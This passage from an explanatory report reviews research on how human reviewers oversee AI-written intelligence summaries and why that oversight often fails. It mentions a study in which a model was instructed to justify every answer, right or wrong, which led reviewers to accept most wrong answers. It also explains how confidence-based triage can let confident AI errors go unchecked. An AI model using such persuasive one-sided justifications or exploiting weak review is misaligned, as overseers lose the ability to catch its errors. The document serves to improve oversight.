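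Fatigue and low motivation can also cause misses. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory by Sterz and colleagues in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. In the study's workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, but that does not show that these methods catch more errors.

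The agency also has to know whether the desk is missing errors or rejecting correct work. Researchers who tested a replica of a military targeting tool on 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Explanations reduced this aversion, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Explanations might therefore help a desk that rejects too many sound summaries, but they could lead a desk that misses errors to miss more.

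### What to display beside the summary

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for checking an AI's answers. In their study, 162 members of the American public each judged 15 answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

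| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time for a correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Detection rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the first two and the 30 percent error rate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. An agency that looked only at accuracy and speed would probably have chosen to show the explanation, although people who saw it accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

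The aids seem to have changed people's willingness to object much more than their ability to tell wrong summaries from correct ones. Applying the signal detection formulas to the calculated rates gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanation. The criterion (*c*), which is higher when people are less willing to object, was about 0.4, 0.1 and 1.2. If the same rates held for 1,000 summaries with 50 errors, reviewers with passages would catch 40 errors and wrongly reject about 150 correct summaries, while those with explanations would catch 20 and wrongly reject about 18. Passages would be the better choice only if catching 20 more errors justified wrongly rejecting about 130 more correct summaries.

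The explanations were also one-sided. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. The model still sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong. The result is a good reason not to ask a model to defend a summary to its reviewer. A model that gave the case for and against might do less harm, which Irons and colleagues suggest testing.

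Explanations can help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. In the border case, a link to the quartermaster's report would make checking easier, while a paragraph about why the exercise explanation is convincing would not.

Retrieved passages can be poor at revealing omissions, because the software in the experiment chose them by matching words in the AI's answer. A search built from "scheduled annual exercise" would mostly return the press items, so the reviewer would see more evidence for the summary's conclusion. The agency should therefore run a second search for what reports would contain if the rival explanation were true, such as "live ammunition" or "leave cancelled". It should also keep the full reports available.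 On answers that combined several facts, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They also scored somewhat higher than people with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Making reviewers think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function makes people think about a question before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by requiring a first judgment before they see its recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, but on average they helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't.

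People often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried shorter prompts on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

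People given what-if questions accepted faulty work most often, and people given assumption questions least often. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant but small (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither group differed significantly from people given no questions, so the experiment supports choosing assumption questions over what-if questions more than it supports adding questions at all. A language model tailored the assumption questions to each plan, while the what-if questions followed a template, which may explain part of the difference.

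The assumption questions did not increase the mental effort people reported. But people rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so an agency that chose prompts based on reviewers' preferences would have picked the less effective type.

Forcing designs do not always work. According to *AI Watchdog*, three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models, cites findings that forcing can worsen automation bias and that physicians can develop "alert fatigue". An analyst who answers the same prompt on 40 summaries a day may soon answer it by habit, and at one minute each, the prompts would take 40 minutes of her day. The agency should start with high-stakes summaries, give the prompt to a random half of reviewers, and keep it only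 if they catch more planted errors than the other half.

### Making it easier to object

Many workflow systems make objecting harder than approving. A reviewer can approve a summary with one click, but to object she may have to find the right wording, enter a reason and send the draft back.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 people. Participants checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. When they thought a figure was wrong, half only had to mark it and half also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections flagged fewer of the wrong figures but also raised fewer false alarms. They were right 68 percent of the time and the others 66 percent, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time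 on the task.

Beck and colleagues attribute the result to people avoiding effort. But false alarms fell too, so people may instead have objected only when they felt sure. Either way, the extra work made them less willing to object, which is a problem when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another make the corrections. In an intelligence agency, a reviewer could flag a sentence with one click and pass it to a second analyst. Reviewer B in the earlier example objected to 59 of 1,000 summaries. If each correction took half an hour, the second analyst would need about 30 hours. Dividing the work this way could also help reviewers who lack the confidence to hold up a product, but only if managers don't penalize them for mistaken flags.

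Two other changes in the experiment had no clear effect. For some participants the AI's first three figures were all correct, and for others they were all wrong, but both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. A few bad examples at the start of a training session may therefore do little to make analysts more careful, though three figures are too few to show how people behave after months with a reliable tool. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference either.

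A bonus doesn't give reviewers knowledge they lack. Participants caught 82 percent of garbled figures but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. An analyst who doesn't know why cancelled leave matters will probably not notice when it is left out, however much the agency pays her.

In one experiment, people who had earlier expressed doubts about AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they raised more false alarms. An agency could pair a skeptic with a more trusting colleague and see whether the pair catches more errors. The experiment did not test whether making trusting people more skeptical would have the same effect.

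### Training and structured challenge

An experiment in a dissertation on military cyber-intelligence tested three techniques closer to analysts' own methods. Its 156 participants worked on intercepts, imagery or open sources, with evidence that varied in ambiguity. Adversarial questioning, which means challenging the AI's conclusion, worked better than generating alternative scenarios or using aids for reasoning about probability. It raised accuracy by 13 percentage points over a control group, and helped more when the evidence was ambiguous.

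This is a very large effect (1.3 standard deviations) from groups of about 39 people, so an agency should try to reproduce it before rewriting its procedures. Accuracy alone also doesn't distinguish catching more errors from raising fewer false alarms. A trial would take little effort. For a month, half of a desk, chosen at random, could spend five minutes arguing against the main judgment of each high-stakes summary, and testers could compare how well the two halves handle planted errors.

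The evidence on training people to recognize their own biases is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had this training made fewer errors on written cases. But Sherbino found that training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases. Jenkins's cases tested for specific errors, so training may work better when it covers particular mistakes than when it gives general advice to think harder.

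Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, told Defense One (2026) that its results suggest training could reduce automation bias in military personnel. That is plausible, but the cadets differed from the civilians in many ways besides their training. An agency can get better evidence by training half of a desk's analysts first and testing everyone a month later. For a desk of eight, a half-day course takes four working days of analysts' time in total. The course should use examples of the errors the desk misses, and the test should use new examples.

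### Sending people only the uncertain cases

If reviewers lack time, the agency can let some summaries go out unchecked. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides the best case for choosing those summaries by the AI's confidence. In its experiment, people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, usually after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50 percent chance.

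On cases where the AI was confident, people also did worse than if they had copied it, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Their reduced effort had only a modest effect on accuracy. On cases where the AI was uncertain, people did better than the AI. The researchers therefore let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and gave people the rest.

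| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its estimates | 74.9% |

The last policy also reduced the average time people spent per statement from about 45 to 20 seconds, counting automated statements as zero.

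These gains depend on a calibrated AI, meaning one that is right 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 percent. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o's estimates against the known answers to about 42,000 statements. A desk is unlikely to have that many fully checked summaries, and it would have to recalibrate after each change of model. The experiment also counted every mistake equally. Its rule could let the AI decide a case despite a 30 percent chance of error, which would be reckless for a warning of an attack.

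Having reviewers check only the summaries that the AI marks as uncertain can catch fewer errors overall if the AI is often confident when it is wrong. Suppose a tool makes a material error in 50 of 1,000 summaries and marks 700 as confident and 300 as uncertain. Reviewers who check all 1,000 catch half of the errors. If they check only the 300 uncertain ones, they have more time for each and catch 80 percent of the errors there, but they miss every error in the other 700.

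| Where the 50 errors are | Errors left after checking everything | Errors left after checking only uncertain summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 14 in confident summaries, 36 in uncertain ones | 25 | 21 |
| 30 in confident summaries, 20 in uncertain ones | 25 | 34 |

Checking only the uncertain summaries leaves fewer errors when

share of errors in confident summaries < 1 − (detection rate when checking everything / detection rate when checking only uncertain summaries)

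The limit here is 1 − 50/80, or 37.5 percent. If 19 or more of the 50 errors are in confident summaries, the desk would do better to keep checking everything.

Omissions could easily push a tool over that limit. A model's confidence may reflect how well the reports support the sentences it wrote, and 29 of the 30 border reports are compatible with an exercise. The tool would probably mark that summary as confident, so the summary would go out without anyone looking for the quartermaster. A system can also miss cases where it should be uncertain, as the tool in the German experiment did when it answered trick questions that had no answer in the articles.

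To test whether the agency can use the tool's confidence to decide which summaries need a check for omissions, testers should prepare sets of reports in which one credible source contradicts many weak ones, and run the tool on them. Planting errors in finished summaries cannot test this, because the tool has already set its confidence by then. If the tool omits the credible source's report in 40 of 100 sets and marks 30 of those 40 summaries as confident, the agency should not use confidence to choose which summaries to check.

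Testers should also fully recheck a random sample of confident summaries from ordinary work. If they find no errors in 300, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent. Until an agency has such evidence, it is safer to assign reviewers by the stakes and by whether the sources conflict.

### When review still fails

Some desks will keep failing after these changes, and the agency then has to decide whether to keep recording sign-offs. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work creates a false sense of security, legitimizes flawed tools, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green would require an agency to justify using the tool at all and to show evidence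 that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both before the agency could adopt the tool.

One reply is that people can oversee AI well under the right conditions, as Sterz and colleagues' four requirements imply. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the full article caught about three-quarters of the wrong answers. But this reply supports Green's demand for evidence, because a policy that only requires a signature does not ensure that the reviewer has the source material or the time to read it.

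Imperfect review still catches some errors. Even the group with one-sided explanations caught about 41 percent. That is a good argument for oversight if the agency would use the tool with or without reviewers. If officials approved the tool only because a person would check it, the fair comparison is between its reviewed output and the work of unaided analysts, which may contain fewer errors.

Green's remedy is hard to apply to intelligence because an agency cannot publish a classified tool's sources or weaknesses. Inspectors general and legislative committees with clearance could review the evidence instead. They would represent the public less directly, but they could refuse to accept the claim that "a human reviews every product" unless the agency also gave them a detection rate.

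If a desk still misses its pass mark after the agency tries a remedy and retests, the agency should stop recording sign-offs there and label the summaries "AI-generated; not checked against sources by an analyst." The label does not make a summary more accurate, and busy officials may ignore it. Staff also remain accountable under Directive 505 for analysis they derive from AI, so an unchecked summary should not go out as a finished assessment. Analysts could still use it to find sources.

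Labeling some summaries as unchecked would give reviewers time to check the others properly. The two reviewers who receive 120 summaries a shift, for example, could read every report behind the six most important and label the other 114 as unchecked.
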